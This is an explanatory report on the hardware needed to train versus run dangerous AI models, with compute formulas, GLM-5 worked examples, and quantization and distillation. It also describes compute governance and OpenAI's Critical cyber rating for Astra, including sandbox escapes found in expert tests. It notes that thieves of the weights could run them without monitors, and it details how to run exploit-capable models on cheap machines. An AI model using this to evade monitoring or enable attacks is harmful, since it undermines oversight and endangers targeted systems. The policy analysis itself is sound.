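# Training compute and inference compute: the hardware needed to create a dangerous AI model and the hardware needed to run one

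## Two different hardware questions

Training compute is the computation used to create an AI model. For the most capable models, this takes a large cluster of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, and a single copy needs only a small fraction of the training hardware. A claim that a dangerous AI system needs a certain amount of hardware may refer to creating the model or to running it. The two amounts can differ by a factor of several hundred, and a rule that restricts one does not automatically restrict the other.

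The difference matters partly because a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Someone who receives a copy can use the model without training one, so they need only the hardware to run it.

### Weights, tokens and training

Today's leading models are neural networks. They perform long sequences of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A model consists of its weights and a program that applies them to an input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each possible next token is, adds one to the end, and repeats the process.

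The weights start out random, so the model outputs gibberish. During pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more likely. The resulting model has learned a lot about the world from the text, but it tends to continue a question with more text instead of answering it.

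Post-training turns this raw model into a usable one. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a comparatively small set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Training compute is the total computation used in all of these stages. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a multiplication of two decimal numbers. Simple formulas estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that post-training typically takes much less computation than pre-training. That described practice in early 2024, and developers have since put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

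Inference is the use of the finished weights, which normally stay fixed. Each new token takes some computation, so one can measure inference compute per token, per task or over a period such as a month.

Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machine and change them by further training. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and cut off an account. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. Theft of a closed model's weights has much the same effect as a download. Sastry and colleagues point out that hackers or insiders could steal the weights and run the model themselves.

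### The minimum to create and the minimum to run

The minimum to create is the least hardware someone needs to train a given capability into a model within a stated time, using the methods available on a stated date. The minimum to run is the least hardware on which a trained model with that capability can do a stated task at a useful speed.

Sastry and colleagues described the AI supercomputers of 2024 as tens of thousands of chips wired together, and estimated that running a single copy of a model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips". A cluster of 20,000 chips is about 550 times as large as one of three dozen. This ratio is rough and varies with the model and the year.

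Inference takes up most of the world's AI hardware because companies serve enormous numbers of people at once. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that 60 per cent of the energy it spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021 went to inference, and an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90 per cent of workload. Someone who wants to misuse a model does not need to serve all those people, so the minimum hardware needed to run it is what one user needs for one job.

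Both minimums depend on the capability in question. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the RAND research institute, estimates the hardware needed for a set of harmful campaigns involving disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and faked images. Ten V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, would exceed even the upper estimates for every campaign, and a buyer could find them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. The estimates assume models of fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models are good enough for these campaigns. The estimates do not apply to an attack on a well-defended computer network, where the smallest adequate model may be many times larger.

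The task also has to be specified precisely. A disinformation campaign of a thousand posts and one of a million posts can use the same model but need very different amounts of computation, so Puri tied each simulation to a historical case. Similarly, finding one flaw in one program is a smaller job than searching all the software a hospital system depends on.

The least hardware needed to train a model also depends on the deadline. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2023, Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, said the training runs that worried him used more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. He thought fewer than 100 actors in the world were doing this, and probably fewer than 30. A run on 1,000 chips for two months takes 2,000 chip-months of work. If the work divided perfectly, 100 of the same chips would finish in 20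 months and ten of them in nearly 17 years. With no time limit, the minimum is too small to be of practical interest. Time also matters when running a model, though on a smaller scale, because a machine that takes a month to produce an answer is of little use to an attacker who needs it today.

Both minimums also fall as methods improve, so each should be stated with a date. Puri averaged the scores on six standard tests for each of more than 5,000 open-weight language models, using a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model size associated with an average score of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, so the real gain in usefulness is probably smaller than the scores indicate. Prices of closed models have also fallen, though price is only an indirect sign of the hardware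 needed. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $120 per million tokens of output in early 2023, and the later GPT-4.1, with comparable results on many tests, cost about a fifteenth of that.

Better training methods likewise reduce the minimum hardware needed to create a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 2023 interview, worried that a model which once took a supercomputer to train might be trainable on a home computer in a decade or two. Heim did not dispute the trend, but he answered that the computation used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, faster than the requirement for any fixed capability was falling, so the big developers would stay ahead of what a home computer could train. That is reassuring about who has the best model, but a fixed capability can still come to require less compute. If that capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, better models elsewhere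 help only as far as defenders can use them.

A fully specified question about training might be, "How many chips of the kind on sale in late 2026 would a group need to train, within six months, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a modern web browser?" The corresponding question about running the model would be, "What is the cheapest machine on which the trained model would find one of those flaws within a week?"

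### What counts as dangerous

A model is "dangerous" here if it has a capability that AI developers or public testing institutes treat as a severe risk, such as carrying out cyberattacks on well-defended targets with little human help or substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of the campaigns in Puri's paper do real damage but fall below that threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for such risks, has two levels, High and Critical. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the models in July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. None reached High in the remaining area, AI self-improvement. The three include Luna, which OpenAI sells as its fastest and most cost-efficient option, so a severe-risk rating is not limited to a company's largest and most expensive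 model.

The current example at the higher level is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model, which was still unreleased. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

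- It can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several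 flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and it does not mean that the model can defeat every target. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that a later variant of Astra for approved security professionals is also rated Critical. That variant, whose safety document is dated 5 November 2026, solved 90 of the 288 challenges in the FrontierCyber test, compared with 96 for Astra, and did not defeat the fully hardened targets.

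Neither condition for Critical mentions chips. The designation describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", in the words of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It does not specify how large a cluster a rival would need to train an equally capable model, or how small a machine could run a copy of Astra. Astra is a closed model, and some of its protections depend on that. Besides training it to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI runs separate monitoring systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when these systems flag an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, and for customers who connect their own software the task stops. Someone who stole the weights could run them on private machines without the monitors.

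### Why governments took an interest in chips

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and governments have since passed laws that place duties on developers when a model's training compute reaches a set amount. The reasoning behind such measures starts from a comparison of what developers need to make a model: data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, so a government that wants to withhold them has to track down every copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA in the 1970s and failed.

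Chips are physical objects, and only one user at a time can use a given chip's computing power. Whoever holds the chip can stop everyone else from using it. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, which is much easier than measuring the talent of a research team. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

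These chips also come from only a few firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced class of chips in 2020. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. NVIDIA had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, when the paper appeared. A government can therefore influence the world's supply through a handful of companies, at least while those shares last.

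An aerial photograph can show a data centre but not the work inside, which may have nothing to do with AI, and a determined owner could build one underground or inside another industrial site. Even so, Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties they consider: how easily an authority can detect it, deny it to someone and measure it, and how concentrated its supply is. They rate a trained model low on detection and measurement, medium on denial, and high only on concentration, since at most tens of organisations develop frontier models.

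A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that an authority would struggle to find it. Models that were expensive to train can also run on cheaper machines after compression, for instance by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of the larger one. Sastry and colleagues accept that controlling chips will work less well against small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to obtain. They conclude that governments cannot rely on policing the use of models and must also monitor their development, where the clusters are large enough to detect. This works only if training a dangerous model still requires such a cluster and the weights stay with whoever trained them.

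## How much computation training and running take

Two short formulas give a fair estimate of both kinds of compute. Write N for a language model's active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for any one token, and D for the number of tokens in its training text. Then:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- Inference compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out both approximations, and forecasters still rely on them.

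GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a useful example because its developer has published the numbers the formulas need. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, gives 744 billion total parameters, 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens of training text. The total is much larger than the active count because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. Most layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In the later GLM-5.2, each token uses eight, plus one that all tokens share, according to *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a profile by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. The formulas therefore use the active parameters, and using the total instead would overstate the computation almost nineteenfold.

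Z.ai has since released several successors, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 file contains about 753 billion parameters, but SemiAnalysis found no statement from Z.ai about how many of them are active. The results for GLM-5 apply to the newer models only if they also have about 40 billion active parameters.

### Where the two and the six come from

A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum, so each weight takes two operations. A tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so it needs about 12 operations. GLM-5 has 40 billion active weights, so it needs about 80 billion operations, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP, for every token it reads or writes.

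This calculation from input to output is the forward pass. During training the software also has to work out how to change each weight, and for that it goes back through the network from the output to the input. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the cost of this backward pass from two calculations at each layer:

- How much would the model's error change if each weight in the layer changed slightly? The software uses the answer to adjust the weights.
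- How much would the error change if each of the layer's inputs changed slightly? Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the software needs this answer to continue backwards.

Each of these is a multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass, so each takes two operations per weight. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight and the forward pass takes two, for a total of six. Training the tiny layer on one token takes about 36 operations.

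Changing the weights also takes some computation, but the software usually does this only once per batch. A batch contains so many tokens that the added computation per token is negligible, as *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, explains.

Developers of closed models often keep N and D secret. For such cases, Epoch's guide gives a second method, which is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the developer achieved. Outsiders usually have to guess that share, and Epoch suggests 30 per cent for large language models.

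### One training run in generated tokens

Dividing the first formula by the second gives 3 × D, so one training run takes as much computation as running the model on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For GLM-5, that is 85.5 trillion tokens. The size of the model cancels out because a model twice as large takes twice as much computation per token in both training and use. For a job of a given length, the ratio of training computation to running computation therefore depends only on how much text the developer trained the model on.

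That amount has grown a great deal. The figures for the first four models in the table come from an Epoch AI dataset. The last column is three times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training tokens per active parameter | Tokens of use that equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 4.2 trillion |
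| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 47 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 44 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 47 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 86 trillion |

The research that produced Chinchilla found that a fixed amount of training compute yields the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers have since gone far past that ratio because a smaller model trained on more data takes less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that tokens per active parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

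If Z.ai had spent the same training compute at Chinchilla's ratio, it would have trained a model with about 239 billion active parameters on 4.8 trillion tokens. Running that model would have taken six times as much computation per token as running GLM-5. The comparison is a little unfair because Chinchilla's ratio came from models that use all their weights for every token, and GLM-5 had only 38 training tokens per parameter when all its parameters are counted. However, the computation needed to run a model depends on its active parameters.

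This trend has made an older rule of thumb less accurate. Epoch AI found that, in models up to 2022, the number of operations in a single inference was roughly the square root of the number used in training. For GLM-5, the rule gives about 2.6 × 10^12 operations, some 33 times what the model needs for a token.

### GLM-5 on a single server

Pre-training GLM-5 took about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.84 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the finished model takes 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so a large job in which it reads and writes a total of 100 million tokens takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/855,000 of the pre-training computation.

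EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calculates training time by dividing 6 × N × D by the number of GPUs and by the speed each one actually reaches. By this method, a server with eight data-centre GPUs, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would take 2.1 billion seconds, or 68 years, to train the model. At the same speed, the server would do the computation for the 100-million-token job in 42 minutes.

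These times rest on several assumptions:

- Every training token goes through the network once in each direction and uses 40 billion parameters. The GPUs divide the work perfectly and never break down.
- Each GPU reaches about 40 per cent of the peak speed of an NVIDIA H800, which is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. GPUs fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume between 15 and 35 per cent for pre-training on this chip. At those rates the server would need between 78 and 183 years, and even at full peak speed it would need 27.
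- The eight GPUs have enough memory between them for all 744 billion weights. Training needs much more memory than that, because the software has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. A real server of this size would probably not manage the run at all, so the 68 years are a measure of the work involved.
- The server works as efficiently when it generates text as when it trains. In practice GPUs spend much of their time fetching weights from memory while a model writes, so the 42 minutes are a best case.

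Faster chips would not change the picture much. With GPUs ten times as fast, training would still take the server nearly seven years.

The gap is much smaller when measured in chips than in operations. A developer with about 2,200 of the same GPUs could finish pre-training in three months if the work divided perfectly among them. That is about 270 times as many GPUs as the server has, and Sastry and colleagues' chip counts also imply a ratio of several hundred. The ratio in operations is larger because the cluster runs for three months and the server for less than an hour.

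### Per token, per task and over a model's lifetime

"Inference compute" can refer to three amounts that differ enormously: the computation for one token, for one task, or for everything that all of a model's users do with it. A person who calls inference cheap and one who calls it the larger part of AI computing may both be right. For GLM-5, the formula gives these figures:

| Use of the model | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with pre-training |
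|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 8 × 10^10 | one 86-trillionth |
| One coding task | 75,000 | 6 × 10^15 | about one billionth |
| One very large job | 100 million | 8 × 10^18 | one 855,000th |
| All users for a year, at 100 billion tokens a day | 36.5 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 43 per cent |

SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own coding test at the highest effort setting. GLM-5.2 wrote about 96,000 per task and scored lower. These figures count only the tokens that the models wrote. If both models use the same computation per token, GLM-5.3 needs about a fifth less per task. The same model can also use more computation per task when a user lets it work for longer.

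The yearly figure assumes the same volume as OpenAI in 2024, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* compared this volume, about 36 trillion tokens a year, with the training of leading models at the time. Those models had trained on something like 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much computation as generating 30 trillion, so the two totals were similar. If GLM-5 had the same traffic, the total computation used for inference would exceed that of pre-training after about two years and four months. With ten times the traffic, this would take less than three months.

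Epoch argued that this similarity arises because a developer can, to some extent, trade one kind of compute for the other. Suppose a company uses one unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute would let it serve users equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use ten units for each and cut the total from 101 to 20. The argument assumes that increasing training compute by some factor reduces the inference compute needed by roughly the same factor, and that the company can predict how much people will use the model.

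Demand has been hard to predict. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply was also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6 times. Over a popular model's lifetime, inference may well use more compute than training, perhaps much more, but an attacker with a single task needs only a tiny part of that inference compute.

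### What the formulas do not include

Both formulas count multiplications by weights but not attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones in its context (the text it is working from). Attention multiplies numbers that the model has computed from the text, and it takes more computation as the context gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens. How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention takes more than half of a conventional model's training computation only when the context is longer than about eight times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens.

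GLM-5.2 accepts a context of a million tokens. To limit computation, the GLM-5 models use sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer scans all the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them for the full comparison. Going by the layer sizes that SemiAnalysis lists, a scan in every layer would take about 7 × 10^11 FLOP for each new token at the million-token limit, more than eight times what the weights take. In GLM-5.2, groups of four layers share one scan, which brings the total for a token, including the weights, down to about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP. This fits Z.ai's statement that sharing reduces computation by a factor of 2.9 at that length. The total is still more than three times 2 × N, so that formula is a good estimate for short conversations but too low for an agent with a very long history.

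The effect on pre-training is smaller because most of GLM-5's training text came in short sequences. The first 27 trillion tokens were in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and only the last 1.5 trillion or so were in sequences of 32,000 to 200,000. If GLM-5 has the same attention layers as GLM-5.2 and every sequence was full, attention adds about a quarter to the 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Z.ai also repeated parts of the forward pass during training to save memory, which the six operations per weight do not include.

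Reinforcement learning adds to training compute because the model has to write its attempts, at 2 × N per token, before it trains on them at 6 × N. The total is 8 × N per token if training uses each token once. GLM-5 wrote 32 attempts at every problem in one stage of its post-training, and further stages followed for agent work and general use. The total is the same for synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, if the model that writes it is as large as the one being trained. Z.ai added synthetic records of agents at work to the later part of GLM-5's training text. It also used language models to score documents for quality, which takes inference compute too.

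Because of these additions, models with the same pre-training compute can differ substantially. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. Some of the exercises in that training took days to complete, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). The formula 6 × N × D, applied to the pre-training text, gives the same result for both models, although GLM-5.3 took more computation to make and is much better at exploiting software flaws.

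Training compute normally means only the computation used to train the final model, and Epoch AI also uses the term this way. It excludes the smaller-scale experiments a developer runs beforehand and the models it trains but never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much this other work costs, using stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax.

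Z.ai's figure covers mid-2024 to mid-2025, before GLM-5 came out. If the share stayed the same, the company spent about eight times as much on research compute overall as on final runs. The multiple is probably smaller when measured in operations rather than dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, as Denain and Wu point out.

A group that already knows which methods work can skip much of this experimentation. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Someone trying to reproduce GLM-5 from its published recipe would still need the computation for the final run, even if every experiment were unnecessary.

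## The smallest machine that can run a given capability

An eight-GPU server would need far longer than 42 minutes to generate 100 million tokens with GLM-5 for a single user, because its chips would be idle most of the time while weights load from memory. Whether a machine can run a model therefore depends mainly on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory.

### Fitting the weights and reading them

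For each token a model writes, the machine has to read every active weight. Two short formulas give the limits:

- Memory for the weights = total parameters × bytes per weight
- Highest writing speed = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per weight)

Bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second. The first formula uses the total parameters because any expert may be needed for the next token, so the machine must have access to all of them. The second formula uses only the active parameters.

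At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, GLM-5 takes up 744 GB, and the machine reads 40 GB for each token it writes. At 4 bits, both figures halve. The table applies these figures to three machines, using their makers' specifications: a server with eight NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPUs, a 2025 Apple Mac Studio workstation with 512 GB of memory, and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming card. The times are for writing 100 million tokens one after another.

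| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | GLM-5 at 8 bits | GLM-5 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 38,400 GB/s | 960 tokens/s, 29 hours | 1,920 tokens/s, 14 hours |
| 512 GB workstation | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | does not fit | 41 tokens/s, 28 days |
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | does not fit | does not fit |

At 8 bits, the server takes about a millisecond to read the weights needed for one token. The arithmetic takes a fortieth of that time at the useful speed assumed earlier for the server's GPUs. The gaming card reads memory more than twice as fast as the workstation, but it has too little memory to hold the model. Twelve such cards would have just enough memory to hold the 4-bit weights.

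A serious cyber task could realistically take 100 million tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models that many per attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 got about as far through the attack's 32 steps as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber skills.

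The table very probably also applies to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because the layer sizes that SemiAnalysis lists add up to about 40 billion active parameters and 744 billion in total. The published file is larger because it includes another layer of about 10 billion parameters, which helps the model draft several tokens ahead.

All these speeds are ideal because they assume that every chip reads at its full rated speed and never waits for another. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* reports that customers receive the model's output at 115 tokens per second, as measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A hosting company divides its chips among many customers, so one user with a whole server might get faster output, but probably not eight times faster.

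The machine also needs memory for the context. A model stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. GLM-5.2 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers, or about 47 GB for a full million-token context at one byte per number. The workstation has room for that alongside the 4-bit weights.

A machine can exceed the one-at-a-time limit by using each reading of the weights for more than one token. This happens automatically with input, because the model can process many input tokens together. An agent usually reads far more than it writes, so a job of 100 million tokens in total would take less time than the table gives. Running several attempts in parallel also helps, though less with a mixture-of-experts model, because each attempt uses different experts. With eight attempts at once, the workstation would write only about 1.8 times as many tokens per second in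 total as with one. With 256, almost every expert is in use at every step, and the server could reach about 13,000 tokens per second at 8 bits. The context of each attempt would then have to stay below roughly 30,000 tokens to fit in the remaining memory.

### Compressing the same model

Quantization reduces both the memory a model needs and the data the machine reads per token. Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits each, and at that precision GLM-5 would take 1,488 GB, too much even for the eight-GPU server. To reduce the weights to 4 bits, software divides them into small blocks and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. If the levels in a block are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The file also has to record the spacing for each block, so Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models instead of 0.5. GLM-5 then takes 402 GB, and the workstation's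 ideal speed drops to 38 tokens per second.

Anyone who has a model's weights can quantize it without a new training run. Hugging Face lists 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3. Quantization introduces rounding error, which seems to be small at 8 bits, since Z.ai ran *GLM-5* at 8 bits to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Rounding to fewer bits does more damage, and long tasks are likely to suffer most. Suppose an agent has to take 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If rounding raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the chance of success falls from 37 to 14 per cent. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the loss would normally be smaller, but a short quiz would barely detect it.

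Another way to fit a large model on a small machine is to keep rarely used weights in slower memory, which suits mixture-of-experts models. In GLM-5.2, about 725 billion of the 744 billion parameters are in experts that the model selects among for each token, and a single token uses fewer than 23 billion of those. Every token also uses about 17 billion other parameters, mostly in the attention layers. At 4 bits per parameter, those 17 billion take about 9 GB, which fits easily on a gaming card. The selectable experts take 362 GB and can be kept in the computer's main memory, with the CPU doing their share of the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis lists KTransformers, a program designed for this arrangement, among those that can run GLM-5.2.

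The owner loses speed instead of quality. A computer with a server-type motherboard and eight channels of DDR5 memory can read about 307 GB per second from that memory. With an RTX 5090, it would generate at most 24 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would take at least 48 days. A typical gaming PC does not have 362 GB of main memory, so most of the experts would have to stay on its solid-state drive. A fast drive, reading 14 GB per second, would need 0.8 seconds to supply the experts for one token, and 100 million tokens would take two and a half years.

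A gaming card can therefore help run a model of this size, but the rest of the computer has to supply the memory. The slow version, at about 1.2 tokens per second, might be good enough for a short job, but a 75,000-token coding task would take about 17 hours.

### Training a smaller model to the same level

Besides compressing an existing model into a smaller file, a developer can train a new, smaller model until it reaches the same level. One technique is distillation, where the small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. These can be finished answers, including the reasoning that led to them, or the probabilities the strong model assigned to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they show which other tokens would have been nearly as good.

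In Epoch's collection of test scores, Qwen2.5 32B, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in September 2024, scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model of the same size and family, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test that depends more on factual knowledge, the score rose only from 70 to 74 per cent. The smaller model seems to have picked up much more of R1's way of reasoning than of its knowledge, although two tests are not enough to establish this.

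Better training data and longer training also help. Makers of small models often combine all of these methods and then quantize the result. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse Spark and intended for agents on consumer hardware. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the model takes about 16 GB, half the memory of an RTX 5090. If the model uses all its weights for every token, an RTX 5090 could generate up to 110 tokens per second, or 100 million in ten and a half days.

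A smaller model has less room for facts and rare skills, so it can match a large one on a test and still do worse on work the test leaves out. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its speed depends less on its total size. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on Hugging Face, gives the example of a model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. For each token, this model reads about as much memory as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, but it holds far more knowledge. Such a model is fast on modest hardware if the hardware has enough memory.

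The new training also takes far more computation than rounding a model's weights, but once a developer releases the small model, everyone else can skip that step. Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. The hosting company Vultr describes it as better than GLM-5.2. At 4 bits it needs 160 GB, compared with 372 GB for GLM-5.2, and the 512 GB workstation could run it at up to 91 tokens per second.

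Further training can improve what a given machine can do without shrinking the model. GLM-5.3 has the same base and size as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai reports that its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Anyone who already had a machine for GLM-5.2 could run GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, without new hardware.

AI Engineer (2026) summarises a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of 51 open models on five standard tests. The number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months, a nearly elevenfold reduction in a year. Puri found a similar rate, about tenfold a year, with a larger set of models. The two results are not fully independent because they rely on some of the same tests, and neither can be used to predict when small models will gain a particular skill.

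### How far a gaming card lags behind the frontier

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card lag the best models of any kind by an average of 6 to 12 months. The card, an RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models of any size have lagged by four months since January 2026.

Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit in each card's memory. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus about 7 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for other software. That gave a limit of 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch then drew one trend line through the scores of the best small models by release date and another through those of the frontier models. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

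| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, illustrates the finding. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, almost the same as OpenAI's o1, released the previous December. Three weeks after EXAONE's release, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 85 per cent.

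Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, because developers cannot memorise the answers to a test in which people ask their own questions. However, LM Arena has other weaknesses. Epoch also found that small models were gaining 125 rating points a year there, compared with 80 for frontier models.

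Epoch's allowance of about 7 GB for context also favours the gaming card. Epoch notes that a reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would take about 16 GB. By Epoch's formula, the largest model that fits on the card would then have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. But Epoch left out models that keep some weights in main memory, and it thinks including them and more heavily quantized models would shorten the lag modestly.

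More important for judging danger, none of the four measures tests days of independent work on a computer network. A study whose abstract is quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026) has a similar limit. It tested more than 20 small models on a million real queries and describes such models as competitive with the frontier on many tasks, but every query was a single exchange. A model can answer a hard question about software flaws and still lose track of a plan after several hours.

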